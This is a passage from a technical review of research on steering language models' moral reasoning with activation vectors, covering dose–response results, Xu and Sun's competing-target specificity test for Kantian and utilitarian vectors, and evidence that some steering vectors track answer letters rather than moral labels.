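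The effects are also modest. The average slope in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.42, so the strongest dose raised the rating by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The increase was about 0.52 points in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and 0.03 in the base version. Instruction tuning made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer but made all four Qwen models about two to four times harder to steer.

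The narrower edit did at least as well as the whole vector on the questionnaire. Yu and colleagues tested it in the four models that had public autoencoders, and its slope was steeper than the whole vector's in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the narrower edit also moved loyalty and authority, which had barely responded to the whole vector.

Ten features chosen for their similarity to a vector worked better than the vector itself, possibly because their sum contains less that is irrelevant to the questionnaire. For a small dose α of a vector v, the score changes by roughly α(g·v), where g is the gradient of the score. If g = (2, 0), the vector (0.6, 0.8) gives a slope of 1.2, because its larger component doesn't affect the score, while the vector (1, 0), which has the same length, gives a slope of 2. The two edits also used different layers, each with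 its own gradient, so the layer could account for part of the advantage.

The narrower edit had a steeper slope, but at the strongest dose it also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points. The whole vector lowered that score by at most 0.6 points. In the other three models, the narrower edit lowered MMLU scores by no more than 1.3 points.

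For whole vectors, MMLU scores fell by at most 2.25 points within the main range of doses in the 11 models checked. The check on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is uninformative because its score had almost no room to fall: it was 26% without any edit, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

A second questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, provides better evidence that the vectors carry moral content. Yu and colleagues built a vector that points from authority toward care, and predicted that it would raise scores for values such as benevolence and lower those for values such as tradition and conformity. They had chosen the layer using the first questionnaire, so the second was a fairer test. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, and all six predictions were right in eight of the 14 models. The six predictions aren't independent, because one of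 the scores is the average of two others. Yu and colleagues also predicted that the same vector would make models describe their politics as more liberal, but this happened in only four of the 14.

### Changing how much circumstances matter

Someone who would never smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer treat a model's responsiveness to such circumstances as a property that an edit can increase or decrease separately from the model's general willingness to break rules.

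They changed dilemmas from MoralChoice in three ways: spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victim's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close (for example, "hostages" with "your family"). The available actions and physical outcomes stayed the same. They then measured how much each change raised the probability of the rule-breaking action.

In most of the 22 models tested, the added circumstances made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. The size of the shift didn't depend on how strictly the model kept to rules in the original dilemmas, which is some reason to treat sensitivity to circumstances as a separate property.

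They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. The people responded most to close relationships (12.2 points), then to vivid suffering (10.5), and least to explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits. Matching the survey would therefore mean raising one kind of sensitivity while lowering another, which a single setting for "utilitarian" or "deontological" wouldn't do.

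For the edit, Sauter and Schirmer subtracted the activations for each original dilemma from those for its changed version. They then averaged the differences with weights

w = max(0, p_changed − p_original)

where p is the probability of the rule-breaking action. If the change raised p by 0.30 in one dilemma and 0.10 in another and lowered it by 0.05 in a third, the three get 75%, 25% and 0% of the total weight. This worked better than a plain average. They made a separate vector for each kind of circumstance, from 106 dilemmas each, and tested them on 32 others in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

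The dose α ran from −5 to 5. The vector doesn't have length one, so α is a multiple of the weighted average difference that the circumstances themselves made at that layer. After the vector was added, the stream was scaled back to its original length, which prevents very long activations but weakens the original signal. If the vector is a fifth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, then at α = 5 the added vector is as long as the stream, and rescaling leaves only 71% of the original signal.

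They chose the layers mainly by how well a probe could tell original from changed dilemmas. For explicit benefits, the probe worked best at a deep layer, but edits at deep layers had little effect in early tests, so they used a middle layer instead. They also found that adding the vector at every token was much more effective than adding it only at the last token of the prompt, where both Shi and Yu and colleagues edit.

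The average effect of the circumstances grew as α rose, and it shrank to zero and then reversed as α fell from 0 to −5. This held for all three kinds of circumstance on dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer had not used to build the vectors, so the edit controls the verdict in both directions.

It is harder to say whether the vector controls sensitivity. The weights favour dilemmas in which the model moved toward breaking the rule, so the vector may largely represent a preference for the rule-breaking answer. The test applied the edit only to the changed dilemmas, so an edit that made the model stricter about everything would produce the same fall. A more direct test would apply the edit to both versions of each dilemma and check whether the gap between them closes. An average of zero could also hide opposite effects in different dilemmas.

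Sauter and Schirmer also tried system prompts that told the model to emphasise or ignore the circumstances. At α = 5, the edit amplified all three effects more than the prompt did. When used to suppress the effects, the prompt pushed that of explicit benefits further below zero than the edit did, while the edit pushed the other two further. But an insensitive model would score zero, so going further below zero isn't better. The edit's advantage is that it allows intermediate doses, whereas it is difficult to word a prompt so that it gives exactly the right amount of sensitivity. The edit lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points.

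### Other ways to set the strength

Some work on moral steering changes when or where the edit applies. SARA, an early example published by Tlaie in 2024, moves a model's activations toward those for one prompt and away from those for another. In 2025, Liga and Yu edited only the last token, used neutral prompts to set a threshold for the edit, and tested the top neurons separately. Li and colleagues argue that models blur distinct moral concepts, and they used sparse features to repair this in Qwen3-8B. Their repair involves training, so a user can't switch it on for a single answer, as they can with the other edits here.

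In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) call a model steerable if, given a list of values and an intensity for each, it writes a response whose measured intensities are close to those requested. This is similar to the calibration Yuan and colleagues aim for, except that the intensities don't have to sum to 1, so a user can ask for a lot of both benevolence and fairness in the same answer.

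This requires a reliable scale for intensity. Kim and colleagues found that asking language models to rate texts from −10 to 10 gave unstable results, with judges disagreeing about whether a text was for or against the value in 48% of cases. They therefore had models compare texts, mostly in pairs, and gave each text a score θ such that the probability of text i ranking above text j is

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

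A text whose θ is 1 higher than another's should win about 73% of comparisons between them. After fitting, they rescale the scores to run from −10 to 10. This reduced the disagreements about sign to 29%. They score a new response by ranking it against texts that already have scores. They fit the scale for each value separately, so a 5 for benevolence and a 5 for fairness may not be equally strong.

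In a study of ten models, Kim and colleagues found that models responded asymmetrically to the requested intensity, and that a strong value can dominate the others when a user requests several at once. Either effect would be a problem for a control meant to adjust values by degrees.

### What the doses and sites have in common

The table covers the three experiments that added vectors to the stream, with the two edits by Yu and colleagues in separate rows.

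| Study | Site of the edit | Dose rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi | One layer, last prompt token | ρ up to 0.14 | Log-odds of "acceptable" moved by 0.6 to 2.9; accuracy rose from 0.613 to 0.650 |
| Yu and colleagues, whole-foundation vector | One layer, last prompt token | Seven values of ρ from −0.20 to 0.20, at the layer with the steepest near-linear response | Ratings rose with the dose in 68 of 70 combinations |
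| Yu and colleagues, ten features | One layer, last prompt token | Same | Slope steeper than the whole vector's in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Sauter and Schirmer | One layer, strongest at every token | α from −5 to 5, in multiples of the average effect of the circumstances on the stream, with length restored | Effect of circumstances reversed at −5 and larger at 5 |

Each of these edits adds a vector to the entire stream, so none is localized in the way Yuan and colleagues intend. They are localized in depth, because each changes only one layer. The edits by Shi and by Yu and colleagues are also localized in position, so they are more confined in both respects than the calibrated method of Yuan and colleagues.

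Shi and Yu and colleagues calibrate the input by stating the size of the push relative to the activations it is added to. This makes pushes comparable across models, but a user can't tell from it what the output will be. Kim and colleagues calibrate the scale on which they request and measure a value. None of the three vector experiments both lets the user request an output and tests whether the model produced it.

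The linear fits by Yu and colleagues would make such a test easy. With a slope of 1.42, raising a rating by 0.2 points should require ρ = 0.14, which could be checked on new questionnaire items. The test would still need to score a competing foundation, because the representations of loyalty and authority lie close together in all 14 models, and an edit meant for one could easily raise both.

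## Control experiments: does a framework's vector deliver that framework?

Steering studies usually compare a vector with random vectors, the unedited model, or both. Shi's framing direction, for example, moved a model's verdicts more than two random directions did. These comparisons can show that the vector's direction matters, but not which part of its content has the effect. Xu and Sun designed a stricter control and applied it to vectors for Kantian deontology and utilitarianism.

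### Why random vectors are not enough

Suppose an experimenter builds a "Kantian" vector in the usual way, from a Kantian instruction and a neutral one. Unlike the neutral instruction, the Kantian one calls for an ethical framework, and it specifies Kant's. The vector is therefore roughly the sum of two parts, one for applying an ethical framework in general and one specific to Kant's.

If only the part for applying some framework affects the model, the vector will make answers more explicitly moral, with more principles cited and more carefully applied. A grader looking for Kantian reasoning will probably find more of it. A random vector contains neither part, so the Kantian vector will score higher even though its effect isn't specific to Kant.

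A better control is a vector built the same way for utilitarianism, since it contains the same request to apply a framework and differs only in the framework. If the utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score as much as the Kantian vector does, the experimenter has no reason to name either vector after its framework. Xu and Sun compare this to a negative control in epidemiology, a second exposure that would produce the same bias as the first but not its suspected effect.

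### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun score every answer for both frameworks. For each framework, a grading model (Qwen3.5-27B) gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard the answer uses, its application to the situation, and the support it gives the conclusion. The score Y is the total divided by 6.

Let Y_K(q) and Y_U(q) be the Kantian and utilitarian scores under a control q, which can be an instruction or a vector, and let q = 0 stand for the unedited model with a neutral prompt. The selectivity of q toward Kant is

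Sel_K(q) = [Y_K(q) − Y_K(0)] − [Y_U(q) − Y_U(0)]

and the specificity of the Kantian vector v_K compares it with the utilitarian vector v_U on the Kantian score:

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Swapping the letters gives Sel_U and Spec(U). The test uses the average of the two specificities, which equals the average selectivity of the two vectors toward their own targets because the unedited scores cancel:

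½[Spec(K) + Spec(U)] = ½[Sel_K(v_K) + Sel_U(v_U)]

These made-up scores show how a vector can look successful and still fail.

| Control | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random vector | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Each vector scores higher than the random one on its own target, by 0.23 for Kant and 0.22 for utilitarianism. But the average specificity is only 0.02, since Spec(K) is 0.75 − 0.73 = 0.02 and Spec(U) is 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02. The average selectivity is also 0.02, based on 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for the Kantian vector and 0.22 − 0.23 = −0.01 for the utilitarian one. A user who asked for Kantian reasoning would therefore get more of other kinds of moral reasoning too.

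Averaging Spec over the two frameworks corrects for one vector having a stronger overall effect than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.30 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.20. Spec(K) would be 0.10, which on its own would suggest a specific effect, but Spec(U) would be −0.10, so the average would correctly be zero. The correction is incomplete if one score is also more sensitive than the other. If the same vectors moved the utilitarian score only half as much, by 0.15 and 0.10, Spec(K) would still be 0.10 but Spec(U) would be −0.05. The average would then be 0.025, even though neither vector is specific to its framework.

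Xu and Sun use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that a difference is small, because an ordinary significance test can miss a real effect in a small sample. They set the margin at 1/12 (about 0.083), half of one rubric point, and resample the situations 10,000 times to get a one-sided 95% upper bound on average specificity. They class a pair as below the margin if this bound is below 1/12 and a second test, which flips the signs of the situations' values, gives the same result. They class a pair as framework-specific if its average is at least 1/12, its interval excludes zero, and the result is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Any other pair is undetermined.

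### Three models and 32 situations

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors came from 64 situations in MoReBench and MoralChoice, with the instruction before the situation in one version and after it in another. The experiments also covered three ways of computing the vectors: the average difference between framework and neutral activations, the main direction of those differences, and the weights of a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of activations.

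Xu and Sun added the vectors at layer 20 of 32, at doses of 1.5 and 3. Three recipes, two doses and three models make 18 main configurations. They evaluated these on eight situations, chosen by a fixed rule before any results on them existed. They later repeated the test on 24 more situations, using the average-difference vectors at dose 3.

Prompts served as the positive control. If prompts could not separate the two scores, the vectors' failure to do so would mean little. The table gives selectivity for prompts and specificity for vectors, which are comparable because both are averages over the two frameworks.

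| Model | Prompt naming the framework | Prompt defining it | Highest upper bound, six vector configurations | Average-difference vectors, all 32 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

All 18 configurations fell below the margin. With 32 situations, the upper bounds for the average-difference vectors were 0.035, 0.028 and 0.012, so the result doesn't depend on the original eight.

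In the teacher's dilemma, one of the eight, most of the Kantian prompt's selectivity in OLMo came from removing the utilitarian reasons. At dose 3, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors each changed only a few words of the explanation and left both scores at their unedited values. The Kantian vector added a remark about the school's reputation for fairness, which is, if anything, an appeal to consequences.

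At dose 1.5, the two vectors in a pair produced the same answer word for word for 20% of pairs in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. At dose 3 the figures were 5%, 8% and 31%. In Llama and OLMo nearly all of these answers differed from the unedited one, so the two vectors had changed the text in exactly the same way. In Qwen most of them were the unedited answer, which shows only that the vectors were too weak to change it. Because no grader could find a difference between identical texts, the matches also put a fairly loose upper limit on specificity. If 20% of pairs are identical, average specificity could still be as large as 0.8.

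Low doses are a problem for the whole main experiment. Dose 3 was only a sixth to a half of a framework vector's natural size, which is the length of the average difference that the instruction itself makes to the stream. Xu and Sun had also set a rule that a useful vector must raise its own target's score by at least 1/12 without damaging the answer. Three configurations passed on the situations used for development, with gains of 0.09 to 0.10. On the eight new situations, all three lowered their target's score by 0.02 to 0.07, and no configuration passed.

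When Xu and Sun checked how the changes grew with the dose, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12 in 14 of 15 cases. A vector with such a small total effect cannot have a selectivity above 1/12. The 18 results therefore mainly show that two weak edits have similar effects, and the claim that the vectors are interchangeable depends more on the experiments with larger doses.

### How well the graders agree

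Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second grader, scored 720 of the same answers per model. It gave every prompt condition and every average-difference configuration the same class as the first grader. On individual answers, the two graders agreed much more closely about utilitarian reasoning (correlations of 0.43 to 0.68) than about Kantian reasoning (0.22 to 0.34). Their agreement on whether an answer applied Kantian standards to the situation was near chance for Llama and below chance for the other two models.

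Prompting scored well, so both graders can distinguish an answer written to a Kantian instruction from one written to a utilitarian instruction. They probably disagree most about mixed answers, such as one that cites both honesty and harm to an innocent student, and steering mostly produces mixed answers. The graders could therefore miss a small but real gain in Kantian reasoning. No human judged the answers, but the first grader passed checks with altered texts. For example, it gave no credit for application when an answer reasoned about a different situation.

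### The shared and specific parts of a vector

The geometry of the vectors does not depend on either grader. Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that distinguishes them:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. If both have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the squared length of d is

‖d‖² = (1 + 1 − 2c)/4 = (1 − c)/2

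and in the same way ‖s‖² = (1 + c)/2. These add up to 1, so (1 − c)/2 is the share of each vector's squared length that distinguishes it from the other. The average cosine was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, which makes the specific share 5 to 8%.

The specific part is about 0.22 times as long as the whole vector, since √0.05 is about 0.22. Adding the Kantian vector at dose 3 therefore pushes the stream about 2.9 units along the shared direction and 0.7 along the specific one.

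The test picks up only the smaller push. For small doses α, suppose that adding αv changes selectivity toward Kant by α(g·v), where g is its gradient. Then

Sel_K(v_K) = α g·(s + d) and Sel_U(v_U) = −α g·(s − d)

and half their sum is α g·d. The shared part cancels even if it favours one framework. This explains why specificity could be low, but doesn't prove that it must be. If the model were very sensitive to movement along d, a push of 0.7 would be enough.

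The vectors depended more on other details of their construction than on the choice of framework. Two vectors for the same framework had an average cosine similarity of only 0.70 to 0.84 when one was built from prompts with the instruction before the situation and the other from prompts with it after. When the two were built from different sources, the average was 0.65 to 0.82. So in all three models, a Kantian vector was closer to its utilitarian counterpart than to a Kantian vector built with the instruction in the other position.

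The difference between the frameworks is small but not due to chance. In a fuller breakdown of the vectors built from average differences, the framework accounted for 4 to 6% of their squared length. When Xu and Sun randomly swapped the Kantian and utilitarian labels within situations, that share was less than 0.3% in at least 95% of the trials.

The shared part was compared with the shifts that other instructions produce to find out what it represents. It was closer to the effect of a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to that of an equally long paragraph of non-moral filler. The vectors for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism also contained this part. At every layer, it accounted for at least six times as much of the vectors' squared length as the choice of framework did.

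Xu and Sun call this component a request to apply a framework, but it may have little to do with ethics. Instructions to answer from an economic or legal perspective also share a large component, and its cosine similarity with the ethical one is about 0.7. These results are equally consistent with the component being a request to adopt some named perspective.

Added alone at its natural size, the shared part also moved answers toward Kant, by between a seventh and a third of prompting's selectivity. Random vectors of the same length moved answers toward Kant by about a tenth, because they lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian one unchanged. The shared part clearly exceeded this drift only in OLMo. A selectivity test on a single "Kantian" vector could therefore come out positive even if the vector were random.

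### Larger doses, more layers and a pair that passes

Xu and Sun then tested pairs of steering vectors at their natural size and at twice that size. They also ran the same procedure on optimistic and pessimistic tones, to check that a pair can pass the test at all. The table gives average specificity, with "m" for pairs that reached the margin and "u" for undetermined ones.

| Pair | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
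|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, natural size | 0.03 | 0.02 u | 0.02 u |
| Frameworks, twice natural size | 0.06 u | 0.14 m | 0.05 u |
| Frameworks, from instructions that only name them | 0.03 | 0.12 m | 0.08 u |
| Frameworks, three layers at once | −0.02 | 0.16 m | 0.03 |
| Tones, natural size | 0.05 u | 0.17 m | 0.11 m |
| Tones, twice natural size | 0.28 m | 0.22 m | 0.28 m |

At natural size, the equivalence test ruled out a useful effect of the framework vectors only in Llama. In the other two models the estimates are small, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. "Interchangeable" is therefore too strong a word for the results at larger doses. Those results do show that framework vectors achieve little compared with an instruction, since no single-layer pair exceeded about a sixth of prompting's selectivity.

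The OLMo pairs that reached the margin would disappoint a user who wanted more utilitarian answers. At twice the natural size, and in the pair from name-only instructions, both vectors made answers less utilitarian, and the Kantian vector did so more strongly. In the name-only pair, the cause was the uneven strength that averaging only partly corrects. At twice the natural size, the damage to the answers also exceeded the limits of the usefulness rule.

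The choice of layer made little difference. Xu and Sun applied the pair of vectors at layers 12, 20 and 26 and, in Llama, at three more layers near the end of the network. Of 24 combinations of model, layer and dose, 18 were below the margin and five were undetermined. The other combination, layer 26 of Llama at natural size, reached a specificity of 0.09. There the Kantian vector lowered the utilitarian score and slightly raised the Kantian score, while the utilitarian vector had almost no effect. Specificity was about zero at layers 28 and 30, so the layer 26 result could plausibly be due to chance, given 24 attempts.

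The tone vectors behaved as steering vectors should. At twice its natural size, each moved answers toward its own tone, and the pair produced 25 to 40% of the effect of tone prompts. All three models were above the margin with both graders. Xu and Sun attribute the contrast to geometry: the cosine between the two tone vectors is 0.2 to 0.5, so by the same formula 25 to 40% of their squared length is specific.

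That probably explains part of the difference, but tone is also an easier target. Adjectives can make almost any sentence sound pessimistic, whereas a Kantian answer has to give particular reasons and leave others out. Testing two targets with closely aligned vectors but simple effects on wording would help distinguish these explanations. The tone scores also lack the checks with altered texts that Xu and Sun ran for the framework scores.

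### Steering along the difference

Steering along the difference between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors removes the part they share, which should help if that part is the problem. At its natural size, this difference vector recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector as long as a framework vector did.

The direction's natural size is small because it is the difference between two vectors with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90, which is about half as long as either vector. At larger doses, the direction recovered more of prompting's selectivity, between a quarter and four tenths, before coherence or factual accuracy fell too far. Random vectors of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times its natural size, the direction recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen but damaged their answers beyond the limits. At that size, OLMo kept writing until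 it hit the maximum length.

So the difference does carry a usable signal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. In Llama and OLMo, the second grader scored the edits in one of the two directions as having no effect or the opposite effect. The measurements also cover only eight situations.

Xu and Sun tested whether a direction averaged over many situations might miss what matters in each one, by building an edit from the test situation itself. They recorded the stream at the last prompt token under the framework instruction, subtracted the stream at the same position under the neutral instruction, and added the difference while the model answered the neutral prompt. Although this makes the state at that token identical to the one under the framework instruction, the edit worked no better than the averaged directions.

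The next experiment replaced the state of the last prompt token at every layer with its state under the framework instruction. The model's probabilities for the first word of the answer then exactly matched those under the instruction, but the rest of the answer hardly changed. The average specificity was between −0.02 and 0.02. In Llama, the Kantian and utilitarian replacements gave identical answers in 9 of 16 cases.

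The structure of a transformer makes this less surprising. Under a real instruction, attention heads can attend to the words "Kantian deontology" and their definition each time the model generates a token. After the replacement, the instruction available to them is neutral at every position except one. The first word of an answer is also likely to be the same under either framework ("Decision", for example), so getting its probability right achieves little. Xu and Sun conclude that the instruction acts through its own positions in the text, which no edit at a single position can reproduce.

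The experiments covered only adding vectors to the residual stream and copying states into it. These methods failed to separate the frameworks, but a trained edit, or one that changes how components pass signals to each other, might succeed.

### A shared subspace for endorsement

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found similar results in a larger set of models, 13 in all, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The directions for six moral frameworks differed but could substitute for one another, some better than others. The paper links the small subspace that the directions share to endorsement, or how far the model approves of something.

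The subspace already existed in models before instruction tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, reshaped it, but later training on human preferences did not. The paper also reports that moral steering changes endorsement about as much as it changes the emphasis on a framework, while the answers still use several frameworks. Turning up "deontology" might therefore also make a model approve of more or fewer things than before.

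This account of the shared part differs from Xu and Sun's, since approval of an act is not a request to apply a theory, but a steering vector could contain both. The two sets of experiments also may not be fully independent. Xu and Sun cite a workshop paper by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan that reports closely matching findings in eleven models and the same number of moral systems. That paper may be an earlier version of the ICML study, and it has the same first author as the competing-target test.

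*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds a comparable pattern in moral foundations. Its directions for six foundations span five dimensions, so the model does not reduce them to a single scale. The paper also examines directions for dilemmas between two foundations, such as fairness against sanctity, and about 90% of each lies outside the space that the six span. The paper suggests that this 90% represents the conflict itself. A direction named after two moral concepts thus consists mostly of something other than those concepts, though geometry alone cannot show what steering with it would do.

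### What this means for calibrated edits

Xu and Sun did not run the method of Yuan and colleagues, and several differences make it unsafe to carry their result over.

Yuan and colleagues compare two gated runs on the same prompt and never subtract a neutral run from a framework run. Their edit moves the stream along the difference between two directions, which cancels anything the two directions share. They also prompt the model to state which of the two frameworks it mainly relies on, so a vector that amounted to "apply some framework" would add little.

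Xu and Sun acknowledge that the calibrated method tries to exclude what the frameworks share, but they write as if it extracts their own between-framework direction, and they cite the recovery of about a tenth as evidence against the method. The two directions differ because Xu and Sun's is a difference between averages, which the calibrated method discards.

However, deriving vectors from contrasts between frameworks does not guarantee that each vector is specific to its framework. According to Xu and Sun, the directions in the eleven-model workshop paper also came from such contrasts, and they still substituted for one another.

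The number of edited layers also matters. When Xu and Sun added vectors at three layers, the result resembled a larger dose at one layer. When they added each situation's own difference at every layer, the models repeated words until they reached the length limit, because each layer's input already contained the shifts from the layers below. The calibrated method should be less prone to this because it sets the projection to a fixed value. If earlier edits have already moved the stream to that value, the next layer adds almost nothing. This may be why Llama still writes fluent sentences when edited at 25 layers.

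The method would easily pass a competing-target test if judged by the names in its answers. The utilitarian shares under its two gated settings differ by at least 46 percentage points in every model, well above the margin of 1/12 (about 8 points).

But that score could not have detected the failure that Xu and Sun found, because the utilitarian and deontological shares always sum to 1 and so can't both rise. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "utilitarianism" from 0.30 to 0.45 and that of "deontology" from 0.20 to 0.30. Both probabilities have grown by half, but the utilitarian share stays at 0.60. When the share does change, the whole change counts as selective, because a gain of 0.1 for one framework is always a loss of 0.1 for the other.

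Yuan and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run the missing experiment. They would let the edited models explain their decisions freely, grade every answer for both frameworks, and compare the 100% utilitarian and 100% deontological settings with the corresponding prompts. A specificity close to that of the prompts would mean gating changes something in the model that adding vectors does not. A specificity below 1/12, alongside a large shift in the frameworks named, would mean the edit changes the label on the reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

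## Measurement checks: what the scores register and how far results carry over

Yuan and colleagues use a framework's name both to select the units they gate and to score the result, so a shift in the score need not mean that the model's reasoning has changed. The required format makes this harder to determine, because the model writes its verdict, then "From a", then the name, then a justification. Since the verdict comes before the name, the score can't show how the model reached it, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how the edits changed the verdicts. The justification comes after the name, and any competent language model will tend to continue "From a utilitarian perspective" with something about consequences. The justification can therefore match the name even if the edit affected only the name.

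A simple test could separate the two routes by setting the edit to 100% utilitarian but starting the model's reason with "From a deontological perspective". If the justification still appeals to overall welfare, the edit has changed the reasoning. If it switches to duties, the edit probably worked mostly through the name. Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

The calibrated edit also reaches the last layer in all three models. After that layer, the model only rescales the stream and multiplies it by the output columns. A shift along the difference between the columns for the two names would therefore change their relative odds directly. Yuan and colleagues don't report how closely their last-layer directions line up with these columns. Such a direct shift can't fully explain the results, though, because editing only layer 17 in Llama still moved the average utilitarian score between 17%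 and 93%.

The researchers defend using the probability of a name as the score on practical grounds. Even human annotators find it hard to say how utilitarian a piece of free text is, and the study of political perspectives that supplied one of the baselines relied on GPT-4o ratings, with only 21 samples annotated by hand. The probability of a name is continuous and needs no judge, which makes it convenient for calibration, but it measures only how likely the model is to produce that name.

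### What the human readers judged

Yuan and colleagues had people check whether the names fit the reasons. They sampled 100 generations per model and recruited native English speakers from the UK and US on Prolific, an online research platform. The annotators read each name and its justification in a single sentence and decided whether the two matched. They accepted 81% of the sentences from Llama and 85% of those from Vicuna. With 100 sentences per model, the 95% intervals are about 72% to 88% for Llama and 77% to 91% for Vicuna. The paper gives no figure for Yi.

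The reason usually fits the name, so the names are not empty labels. But there is no comparison with unedited models, so we can't tell whether the edit weakened the connection between names and reasons. It would have done so if unedited Llama had scored 95%, for example, but not if it had scored 81%. The annotators also saw the name before they judged the reason, and a vague reason such as "this was respectful to everyone involved" could pass under either name. A stricter test would hide the name and ask annotators which framework the reason came from.

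The check also provides little evidence about weights between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't state which weights the sampled sentences came from, and each sentence names only one framework, so a match can't show that a request for 0.7 produces a 70:30 balance of considerations.

The mismatches could also distort the calibration. Suppose every mismatched justification in Llama argued from the other framework. If 70% of responses named utilitarianism, the share that reasoned as utilitarians would be

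0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19 ≈ 0.62

If all responses named utilitarianism, the share giving utilitarian reasons would be 0.81, and if none did, it would be 0.19. So if the share naming utilitarianism rose from 0 to 1, the share giving utilitarian reasons would rise by only 0.62. These figures are rough because some mismatched justifications probably fit neither framework.

### Letters and moral labels

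In their test without framework names, Yuan and colleagues had the model answer A or B, which raises the same question about letters. To answer it, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, developed a method that builds a steering vector with one assignment of letters to answers, freezes it, and then reassigns the letters.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset was NormBank, in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompts listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. To build a vector from taboo to expected, they subtracted the average activation for taboo contexts from the average for expected ones. The right answer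 was always C in the expected contexts and A in the taboo ones, so the vector could contain a difference between letters as well as norms.

They built three such vectors, one for each pair of labels, in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each vector on up to 512 new pairs of contexts, with the letters assigned to the labels in all six possible ways. For example, when A means normal, B expected and C taboo, a vector from taboo to expected should favour B if it follows the moral label, and C if it follows the letter that meant expected when the vector was built.

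The table shows how much the gap between the target's log-likelihood and the source's changed on average, minus the change that random vectors of the same length produced. A change of 3.07 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Change toward the old letter | Change toward the moral label |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
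| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors favoured the old letters under every reassignment. Anyone who tested them only with the original letters would have seen a gain of 4.63 and probably attributed all of it to the model's grasp of social norms.

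Vectors that only moved the letters would also produce negative numbers here, so these numbers don't mean that the vectors pushed the model against the moral label. Suppose a vector only raises the old target letter and lowers the old source letter by the same amount. When A, B and C mean normal, expected and taboo, the vector from taboo to expected still raises C and lowers A. But "expected" is now B, which hasn't moved, and "taboo" is now C, which has gone up, so the gap between the labels shrinks by half as much as the gap between the letters grows. The other two vectors give the same result, so pure letter-following predicts about −1.5 in the second and third rows. In the last three rows, where only two labels trade places, the three vectors' gains and losses cancel, so the prediction is 0. All five measured label changes are above these predictions, so the vectors seem to carry some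 of the moral label too.

A larger experiment supports this. Gao and colleagues crossed the six assignments with six orders of the rows on the page and three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 conditions. They could then compare three explanations: the moral label, the identifier's place in its set (C corresponds to Z and 3), and the row. Averaging over all six assignments largely cancels the by-product described above.

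| Model | Moral label | Place in the identifier set | Row on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The moral label had the largest effect in Qwen, while the identifier had the largest effect in the other three models. The identifier effect was much weaker with new identifiers. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, so most of it depended on the specific letters A/B/C.

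Before steering, the models classified only 47% to 51% of the contexts correctly, where guessing would give 33%. But Gao and colleagues still found a larger identifier effect than label effect when they kept only the pairs that a model had solved under all six assignments, so inability to do the task doesn't seem to explain the result.

### The part of the vector that moves letters

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. For each training prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores with respect to the stream vector. This gradient is the direction in which a small change most increases the preference for one letter over the other. They collected these gradients and kept the 4 to 16 main directions among them, depending on the model. Any steering vector splits into a part inside the space these directions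 span and a part at right angles to it,

v = v∥ + v⊥

and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to that of v.

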